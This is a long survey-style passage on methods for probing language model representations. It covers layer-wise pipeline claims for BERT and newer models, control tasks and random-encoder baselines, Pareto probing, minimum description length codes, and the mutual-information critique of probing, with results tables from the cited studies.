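Tenney and colleagues judged the order by looking at their results. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested it statistically. Across the eight tasks, a task's place in the pipeline correlated very strongly with its expected layer (r = 0.933) but only weakly with its centre of gravity (r = 0.319). With so few tasks, the second correlation could easily be chance.

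This objection to the original claim is weaker than it seems, because the eight tasks include relations and proto-roles, which Tenney and colleagues did not include in their five-step order. Even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so two tasks with nearly even weights will lower the correlation even if the other tasks are in order.

The objections to the expected layer are more serious. Niu and colleagues point out that layer numbers are ordinal. Layer 8 comes after layer 4 but isn't twice as deep in any meaningful sense, so an average of layer numbers has no clear meaning. The expected layer also mixes up where the gains occur with how evenly they are spread. A task that gained equally from all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, well above that of a task that gained mostly from the lowest layers, even though no layer contributed more than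 any other. In BERT, the tasks later in the pipeline also have more evenly spread gains (r = −0.869), so it is hard to tell whether depth or spread explains their order. Every task had its largest single gain in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it was in the first layer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

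Niu and colleagues also re-examined a similar claim by Jawahar and colleagues, who had applied Conneau's ten sentence-level tasks to BERT and found surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed level was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Niu and colleagues then used their own probe, GridLoc, which learns to weight layers and token positions separately for each sentence. Over 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training, the correlations were 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The surface tasks therefore belong to lower layers, but the syntactic and semantic tasks are nearly indistinguishable by depth. This may be partly because of how the tasks were sorted, since the "semantic" group includes tense and number,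 which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammatical.

The layer that the GridLoc probe weighted most heavily varied between sentences and random seeds, but the word it weighted most heavily was much more stable. For tense, the probe put its weight on the verb, and for subject number, on the subject noun, usually at every layer.

The layer where a probe scores best need not be the one where the information first appears. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured how much a probe improves when it is given a layer in addition to the one before it. In one comparison, they separated words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that don't, such as "Met" as a noun. Unusual tags depend more on context, so one would expect them to emerge deeper in the network.

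Ordinary probe accuracy agreed with this expectation. Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, it peaked at layer 6.1 for unusual tags and 3.6 for common ones. But the largest gain over the previous layer came at layer 1.3 for unusual tags and 2.1 for common ones, the reverse of the expected order. About 76% of the total gain came in the first three layers in both cases. Results for a second pair of tasks, finding a word's parent and its grandparent in the dependency tree, fit the expected order by some measures, but the patterns differed between the seven models.

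### The effect of labels and training

Even a perfect measure of depth would depend on the choice of labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared semantic role inventories on the same sentences, so any change in the layer profile had to come from the labels. They used PropBank, FrameNet and VerbNet. VerbNet groups verbs partly by their grammatical behaviour and had 23 roles in the English data. Unlike the original design, theirs gave the verb and its argument separate mixing weights.

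For the argument, the semantic-role probe drew mostly on the same layers as a dependency probe. For the verb, the layers depended on the set of roles being predicted. With PropBank, the probe again favored the layers that were best for dependencies, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it favored lower layers, where probes find the identity of the word. This makes sense, because a FrameNet role such as Buyer belongs to a particular kind of event, so the probe needs information about which verb is involved, whereas PropBank uses the same numbered roles for all verbs.

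German PropBank also has numbered roles, but its labels come from a corpus with FrameNet annotation and are consistent only within each frame. Its verb profile resembled FrameNet's rather than English PropBank's. The place of "semantic roles" in the pipeline therefore partly reflects the use of PropBank, the most syntactic of the three inventories. The broader trend still held in this study, with word-level tasks early and natural language inference deeper than the rest.

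Which layers carry which information also varies between models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order of layers in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one as in English BERT, though the information for each task was spread over several layers. But Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues found in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) that changing the pretraining objective or architecture can change where the information is. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect words that another network has swapped in, tended to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. Tenney and colleagues found that the first of ELMo's two contextual layers was the most informative for every task.

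### Layers in current generative models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3 without training a classifier. DeepSeek-V3 is a generative model with 671 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than BERT. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with an English paraphrase. To compare two sets of matched sentences at a given layer, they checked whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have counterparts that are close neighbours in the other. The measure is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

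When the researchers joined the vectors of each sentence's last few tokens, similarity between the syntactic pairs was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. The same patterns appeared in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

This agrees with the pipeline account in that meaning becomes prominent after syntax. But the syntactic signal stays strong throughout, so the result doesn't suggest that the network finishes with syntax and moves on. The early part of that signal may also be weaker evidence of syntax than it looks, because the pairs match in their parts of speech, which word identity alone mostly predicts, and joining the vectors in order lines up words of the same class.

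Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also found grammatical information at all depths when they trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. A linear probe could extract inflectional features, the kind of information that word endings carry, throughout each network. Word identity was easy to extract in the early layers but harder in later ones. Two properties are not enough to test the whole pipeline, but the results show that a low-level grammatical property need not become harder to extract as the network represents other things.

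Word meanings also probably don't combine at any particular depth. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as predicting a word from its definition. When they merged the vectors within each phrase at different layers, performance fell substantially, especially in the early and middle layers. They concluded that models combine meanings in a way that is distributed across the network.

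The point in the layers where a sentence's large-scale syntactic structure takes shape may still affect what a model can do. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) found that this point is critical for downstream performance.

The pipeline holds as a rough tendency, with surface information strongest in early layers and sentence meaning becoming prominent in later ones. The evidence for a fixed sequence of stages is much weaker. The order of the finer steps, such as dependencies before semantic roles, depends on the measure, the labels and the model.

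Whether the later information depends on the earlier is a separate question, on which Acevedo and colleagues have some evidence. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntactic "centroid" $S$, and averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic one. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector $X$ that points in the direction of a centroid:

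$$X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}S$$

Removing the semantic part left syntactic similarity almost unchanged, while removing the syntactic part changed semantic similarity more. A pipeline in which meaning builds on syntax would produce this asymmetry. But removing the centroid of a randomly chosen, mismatched syntactic pattern also lowered syntactic similarity, and did so strongly in the middle layers when the token vectors were joined. Syntactic centroids may therefore contain much information common to all sentences, and removing that shared information could be enough to lower semantic similarity.

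## Control tasks and random baselines

A probe is a trained classifier, so its score may reflect what it has learned as well as what the vectors encode. If the vectors preserve the identity of every word, a probe with enough capacity and examples can learn a tag for each word, and it could learn nonsense tags just as well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) directly measured how easily probes memorise, which a lexical baseline does not show, by giving them a task that they can solve only by memorising.

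### Building a control task

A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as a linguistic task, but its labels are random. For part-of-speech tagging, the outputs are the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated newspaper text. Hewitt and Liang drew one tag $C(v)$ at random for each word type $v$, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. The labels for a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are then

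$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

If "met" randomly draws the adverb tag, its label is "adverb" in both "we met" and "the met is closing soon". Each tag's chance of being drawn was proportional to its frequency in the corpus, so the mix of labels stays about the same as in the real task.

Grammar does not help predict these labels. To label "met" correctly in a test sentence, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and apply the tag it learned for that word in training. The best expected score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word also appeared in training, plus the share guessed correctly by chance among the rest.

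Dependency edges need a different design because the correct output is the position of a word's parent in the tree, and sentences vary in length. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "chef" gets the last-word rule, its control parent is always the last word of the sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", that is "food" instead of the true parent, "was".

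Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

### How much the probes could memorise

Hewitt and Liang ran both kinds of task on ELMo's first contextual layer. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was a bilinear model, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a single weight matrix. The networks in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless otherwise noted.

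| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | Network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | Network with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Network with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
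| | Network with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so it can also memorise a good deal.

Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, was the usual way to constrain a probe. It helped the bilinear probe considerably but slightly lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech network. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the dependency network more selective but lowered its accuracy by about two points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges.

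Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did. The linear probe and the network reach nearly the same accuracy (97.2 and 97.3) from the same vectors, and what those vectors encode about parts of speech doesn't depend on which probe is used. The network's lower selectivity only makes its accuracy weaker evidence of what they encode.

The two probes made different mistakes. The network was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns before another noun, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun where the annotators had marked a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that the linear probe was less able to make.

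### Comparing ELMo's layers

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found parts of speech easier to extract from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and the linear probe's accuracy is likewise higher on the first layer, at 97.2 against 96.6. But its selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the context-free word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy may have little to do with how well it represents grammar.

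This is a good reason to distrust the accuracy comparison, but it doesn't establish that the second layer is better. The second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its control accuracy, which is six points lower. Control accuracy will fall whenever word identity becomes harder to extract, whether or not the layer encodes more grammar. The reversal also does not appear with the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where the first layer has higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

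### Encoders with random weights

Another control keeps the real labels but removes the pretraining. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed a randomly initialized, untrained LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They compared it with language models of the same architecture and with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for the untrained network's first layer and for the better layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

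| Share of probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Pretraining appears to add only about three points of tagging accuracy when the probe trains on all the data, but it adds twenty with 1% of the data, where the untrained network does worse than the most-frequent-tag rule. Zhang and Bowman reasoned that a random network still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. The classifiers did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with vectors from any trained one. The language model's lead on tagging therefore can't come from a better record of the surrounding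 words.

The untrained network also tagged parts of speech more accurately from its first layer than from its second (93.7 against 90.5). The architecture, rather than training, may therefore partly explain why part-of-speech information tends to appear in early layers.

Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls by running an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's context-free vectors. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from the network's output and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. This small difference in accuracy is little evidence that the second layer has learned about parts of speech. The difference in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe depended less on word identity when it read the second-layer vectors.

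For whole sentences, random encoders came even closer to trained ones. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, combined pretrained word vectors using three kinds of random network and trained only a linear classifier on the result. Across ten benchmark tasks, the best random encoder for each task averaged 1.7 points behind InferSent, which learns from labelled inference data, and 0.4 points ahead of Skip-Thought, which had taken about a month to train. On SST-2, the best random encoder scored 83.0, compared with 83.5 for InferSent and 82.9 for Skip-Thought. The comparison with Skip-Thought is not quite fair because Skip-Thought used older word vectors.

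Training did help on probing tasks that depend on word order. Skip-Thought scored 69.4 at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, against 62.9 for the best random encoder, although InferSent scored only 57.3. Wieting and Kiela also point out that a baseline should have as many dimensions as the encoder it is compared with, because a longer vector gives the classifier more weights to train. Randomly projecting 300-dimensional word vectors to 4,096 dimensions before pooling them raised accuracy on one inference task from 78.7 to 82.7.

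The random baselines in these experiments randomize different parts of the model. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network also had random word vectors, so the performance gap between it and a trained model reflects everything that pretraining contributes. Wieting and Kiela kept pretrained word vectors, and the orthonormal version of ELMo in the edge probing experiments did too, so those gaps reflect only what the network learned about combining words.

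### Should a probe be simple?

One argument for linear probes is that a simple probe has less room to memorise. Another is that a network's layers are supposed to make information available to a final linear classifier, so it is reasonable to test what such a classifier can extract. However, pretraining does not require a language model to arrange grammatical properties linearly, so a simple probe may miss properties that the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this. Even with settings chosen for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers scored 92.8 on dependency edges, compared with 91.0 for the bilinear probe.

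In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that preferring accurate probes and preferring simple ones both lead to absurd results if taken far enough. If only accuracy matters, the ideal probe will extract everything the sentence reveals about its labels, so its score will reflect the sentence instead of the encoder. Judging by simplicity alone makes a one-hot vector, which encodes only the word's identity, the best representation. This is because the simplest probes can use little beyond word identity, and a one-hot vector supplies it in the most accessible form.

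Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes on each representation and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives a single score for the representation, though they advise showing the curves as well.

This requires a measure of complexity, and they tried several. One was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix, which reflects how large the weights are and how many independent directions the matrix uses. Another was the probe's accuracy on its training data after they shuffled the labels. This resembles a control task, except that they shuffled the labels token by token, so "met" could have a different tag each time it appeared.

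One-hot vectors and fastText's context-free word vectors both beat a multilingual BERT on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of probe complexity as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking words up in a dictionary built from the training labels gets 86% of English parts of speech right, and 68% of dependency labels. They therefore switched to predicting whole dependency trees, using a parser that couldn't combine context itself. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT was also ahead in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi.

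Part of the dispute over probes is about tasks. When word identity nearly solves a task, we can't learn much about context from either a simple probe or a complex one. On harder tasks, the choice of complexity measure still matters, and Pimentel and colleagues regard that choice as an open problem. Code length is another attempt to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. It counts the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors, and researchers have applied it to these control tasks.

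### When the two controls disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested a method that looks very selective by one control and unselective by the other. They appended the marked word to the sentence, fed both to a frozen GPT-2, and read the label off the model's next-token prediction instead of putting a classifier on top of the vectors. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the input. They compared this method with a linear probe and a small network, on the pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

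| Probe | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: control | Selectivity | Random: real tags | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it ranks best when they are tested on a random model, because its accuracy there is barely above the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the random-model result. They argue that control accuracy can't measure the probe alone, since it drops for all three methods when random vectors replace the pretrained ones.

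They are right about that, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers depends on the same fact. But the random model is not a neutral baseline either, because a prefix works by steering the model's own computations, and a random network may have none that are useful to steer. On the pretrained model, the same prefix learned arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the words, so it clearly can memorise there. Both controls measure a probe and a representation together, so a ranking of probes by either control may not hold for another encoder.

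### Adapting the controls

Control tasks are still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting them, using the least expressive probe that will do, and comparing against random representations. But the original design only works if some unit, such as a word, appears in both the training and test data and can be given a fixed random label.

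Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, could follow the control-task design closely for parts of speech in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer of their seven models except in Igbo. They saw no obvious way to assign random labels to names, which can span several words, and the topic of a news article does not belong to any single word. For these two tasks they used encoders with random weights as baselines.

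In other studies, the recurring unit is larger than a word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties across 19 stages in the training of two Pythia language models. Some of the properties were statistics of word sequences, such as a token's probability given the two before it, so for the control they assigned one random value to each pair or triple of tokens.

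The unit can also be a position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from a model's step-by-step solutions and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether the inserted state would lead to the right answer. Early states led to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the solution a state came from.

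They used two controls. The first gave every state at the same position the same random label, to test how well the probe can memorise positions. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average score was 0.84 with the real labels, 0.62 with the first control and 0.55 with the second, where 0.5 is chance. Unlike ordinary control tasks, the second control estimates how much the probe can gain on the real task by using only the success rate of each position, which here was about 0.05 above chance.

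Shuffling labels without regard to any such unit is a much weaker check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes for a three-way property fell to 33.2% when trained on shuffled labels, almost exactly chance. No probe could do better on new examples, however much it had memorised, because the shuffled training labels are unrelated to the test labels. This check can therefore reveal a faulty evaluation, but not a probe that memorises words.

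Sometimes it is simpler to prevent memorisation from helping by testing the probe only on words that were not in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes probes trained and tested this way to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. Conneau and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with the verbs in their tense task. The probe can still exploit regularities that hold across words, such as common endings.

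## Code length, mutual information and usable information

Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their networks, and Zhang and Bowman had to cut the probe's training data, before the random baselines fell clearly behind. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a single measure that accounts for both the probe's size and the amount of data it needs. They count the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The total includes bits for the probe itself, so a probe that reaches high accuracy by memorising still produces a long code.

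### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice has a corpus with a vector $x_i$ and a part-of-speech tag $y_i$ for every word. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags without error in as few bits as possible. If neither knows how vectors relate to tags, each word's tag takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. The training portion of the Penn Treebank has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so this uniform code takes $950{,}028 \times \log_2 45$, or about 5.2 million bits.

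A probe can shorten the message. If it gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, an efficient code sends that tag in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A tag with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The total is the probe's usual training loss, the cross-entropy, expressed in bits:

$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

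But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. If sending it didn't count toward the length of the message, she could store every tag in its weights and send nothing else. The message therefore has to include the probe, and Voita and Titov describe two ways to do this.

In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the tags in blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, and Bob learns the probe from the tags he has already received:

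$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_{j-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here $\theta_{j-1}$ stands for the weights of a probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ examples, which Alice uses to send block $j$. Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first ends after 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far. For the Penn Treebank, the exchange goes as follows:

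1. Alice sends the first 950 tags with the uniform code, which takes about 5,200 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those 950 tags. They have agreed on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice encodes the next 950 tags with this probe, and Bob decodes them with his copy.
4. Both train a new probe on all 1,900 tags, Alice uses it to send the next 1,900, and so on. For the last block they train on half the corpus, and Alice sends the other half.

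An invented example with four tags and 800 words shows what this adds to a normal test score. The table gives the average code length per tag in each block for two encoders, A and B.

| Words | A: bits per tag | A: total | B: bits per tag | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
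| All | | 390 | | 610 |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so a test at that point would not distinguish the encoders. B has the longer code because its probe needed more examples to predict that well.

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights first and then the tags:

$$L^{\text{var}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)}_{\text{model cost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]}_{\text{data cost}}$$

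Here $L_{p_\theta}$ is the number of bits it takes to send all the tags with a probe whose weights are $\theta$.

Alice and Bob agree in advance on $\alpha$, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which describes how precisely each weight has to be set. The code length of the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\beta$ departs from $\alpha$. The more precisely a weight must be set to avoid harming the predictions, the more bits it adds. Training minimises the total code length of the model and the tags, so a more precise weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the tags than it adds to the model. Voita and Titov's method also removes units that the probe can do without.

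### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using ELMo's vectors and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Variational: real | Variational: random | Online: real | Online: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
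| 0 (context-free) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. The variational code needs 85 kbits for the real tags, about a sixtieth of the uniform code, and 470 kbits for the random tags. That is roughly 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.5 bits per random tag. Much of the difference comes from the size of the probe. After pruning, its hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

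On layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags is longer (267 kbits against 163). Voita and Titov call the code length correct here and the accuracy wrong. That is a little too harsh, because random tags are more predictable from context-free vectors: they depend only on the word, while real tags can also depend on the sentence. The code for the random tags is longer because the probe must learn each word's arbitrary tag separately. Real tags follow patterns that many words share, so the probe can learn them with fewer bits.

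The researchers repeated the experiment with ten probe sizes. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code for random tags was always longer. The researchers conclude that code length makes it unnecessary to search for a good probe setting. That is true for determining which tags have the longer code, and for the code lengths of real tags, which stayed between 82 and 85 kbits on layer 1 with the variational code. The lengths for random tags were less stable, ranging from 468 to 648 kbits.

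Code length also ranks ELMo's layers 1 and 2 consistently, while accuracy does not. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48 on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38 and 97.48. Layer 1 had the shorter code every time. Selectivity, however, favoured layer 2, so the choice between the layers still depends on the measure.

### Trained and random encoders

On seven edge probing tasks, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with the version that has random orthonormal matrices above the context-free layer. The table gives code lengths in kbits for layer 0, which both versions share, and for layer 1 of each.

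| Task | Variational: layer 0 | Trained | Random | Online: layer 0 | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 | 273 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 603 | 877 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 158 | 80 | 103 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 34 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 411 | 228 | 306 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
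| Relations | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

For parts of speech, the trained encoder's accuracy is only 2.1 points higher, but the random encoder's variational code is 31% longer. For constituents, the random encoder's code is 45% longer, at 877 kbits compared with 603 for the trained encoder.

Code length separates the trained encoder from the random one less clearly on coreference. The random encoder's variational code is only 8% longer than the trained encoder's on layer 1, and it is slightly shorter on layer 2, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8. The gap is wider with the online code, but the random encoder's code is then also longer than that of the context-free vectors.

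The variational and online codes agree closely on the trained encoder but not on how much random mixing helps, although Voita and Titov stress their agreement. For constituents, ELMo's trained layer saves just under 580 kbits over layer 0 under either code. The random layer saves 304 kbits under the variational code but only 68 under the online code. A plausible reason is that a probe needs many examples to use randomly mixed context, which would lengthen the online code in particular. This explanation fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that an untrained network does badly when the probe has little data.

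### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that the ranking of ELMo's layers by online code length depends on the number of labelled examples. With 461 examples, the context-free layer had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 examples its code was 76% longer than layer 1's. A small sample favours vectors that a probe learns from quickly, even if the probe's predictions stop improving early.

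Their alternative, surplus description length, requires the experimenter to choose a target loss $\varepsilon$ and adds up only the loss above it:

$$m_{\text{SDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

$L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, and the bracket counts as zero once the loss falls below the target, so more data adds nothing to the total. With a target of 0.1, the probe on layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and the probe on layer 2 needed all 474,838, while the probe on the context-free layer never reached the target. When there are too few examples to reach the target, the method gives only a lower bound and does not identify the best representation.

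Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the online code to study fine-tuning. They take the code length of the training labels, sent as the model learns, and subtract the code length the finished model would need for the labels of the same number of new examples. They interpret the difference as the predictive information that training has put into the weights. They aim to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one.

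Recent probing papers that use the online code often report "compression" instead of a code length, but they define it differently. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code length by the online code length, so higher is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) inverts the fraction.

### The data-processing argument

All these code lengths count the effort of learning to predict the labels. *Information theoretic probing for linguistic structure* presents a case for ignoring effort. Its target is the mutual information between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$:

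$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits per tag for someone who knows only how common each tag is, which is 3.61 in the English data the paper uses. $H(T\mid R)$ is the average for an ideal observer who also sees the vector. Nobody can compute the second quantity directly, but the average loss of a probe $q$ is never below it:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

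The last term, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true probabilities $p$. A probe with a loss of 0.23 bits therefore shows that the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits. A probe with a lower loss brings this bound closer to the true value, which is the paper's reason for always preferring the best probe. Strictly, "best" means lowest loss, though the probe with the lowest loss is usually also the most accurate. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has just learned the task is a false dichotomy.

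The argument then turns against probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to some data can't increase the information the data contains about anything else. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence $S$, so they can't contain more information about the tag than the sentence does. And if no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them. The inequality then applies in both directions:

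$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)\big)\;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The same would be true of ELMo or a network with random weights, as long as different sentences give different vectors. An ideal probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine the tags of their words, and could not show what BERT had learned.

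The premise that every sentence has its own vectors was originally a mild assumption, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for left-to-right transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT. Different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, both when the weights are random and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two texts that shared a vector, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a layer's vectors. The proof doesn't cover BERT, but it supports the central point that preserving the whole text can't be evidence of learning if the untrained network already does so.

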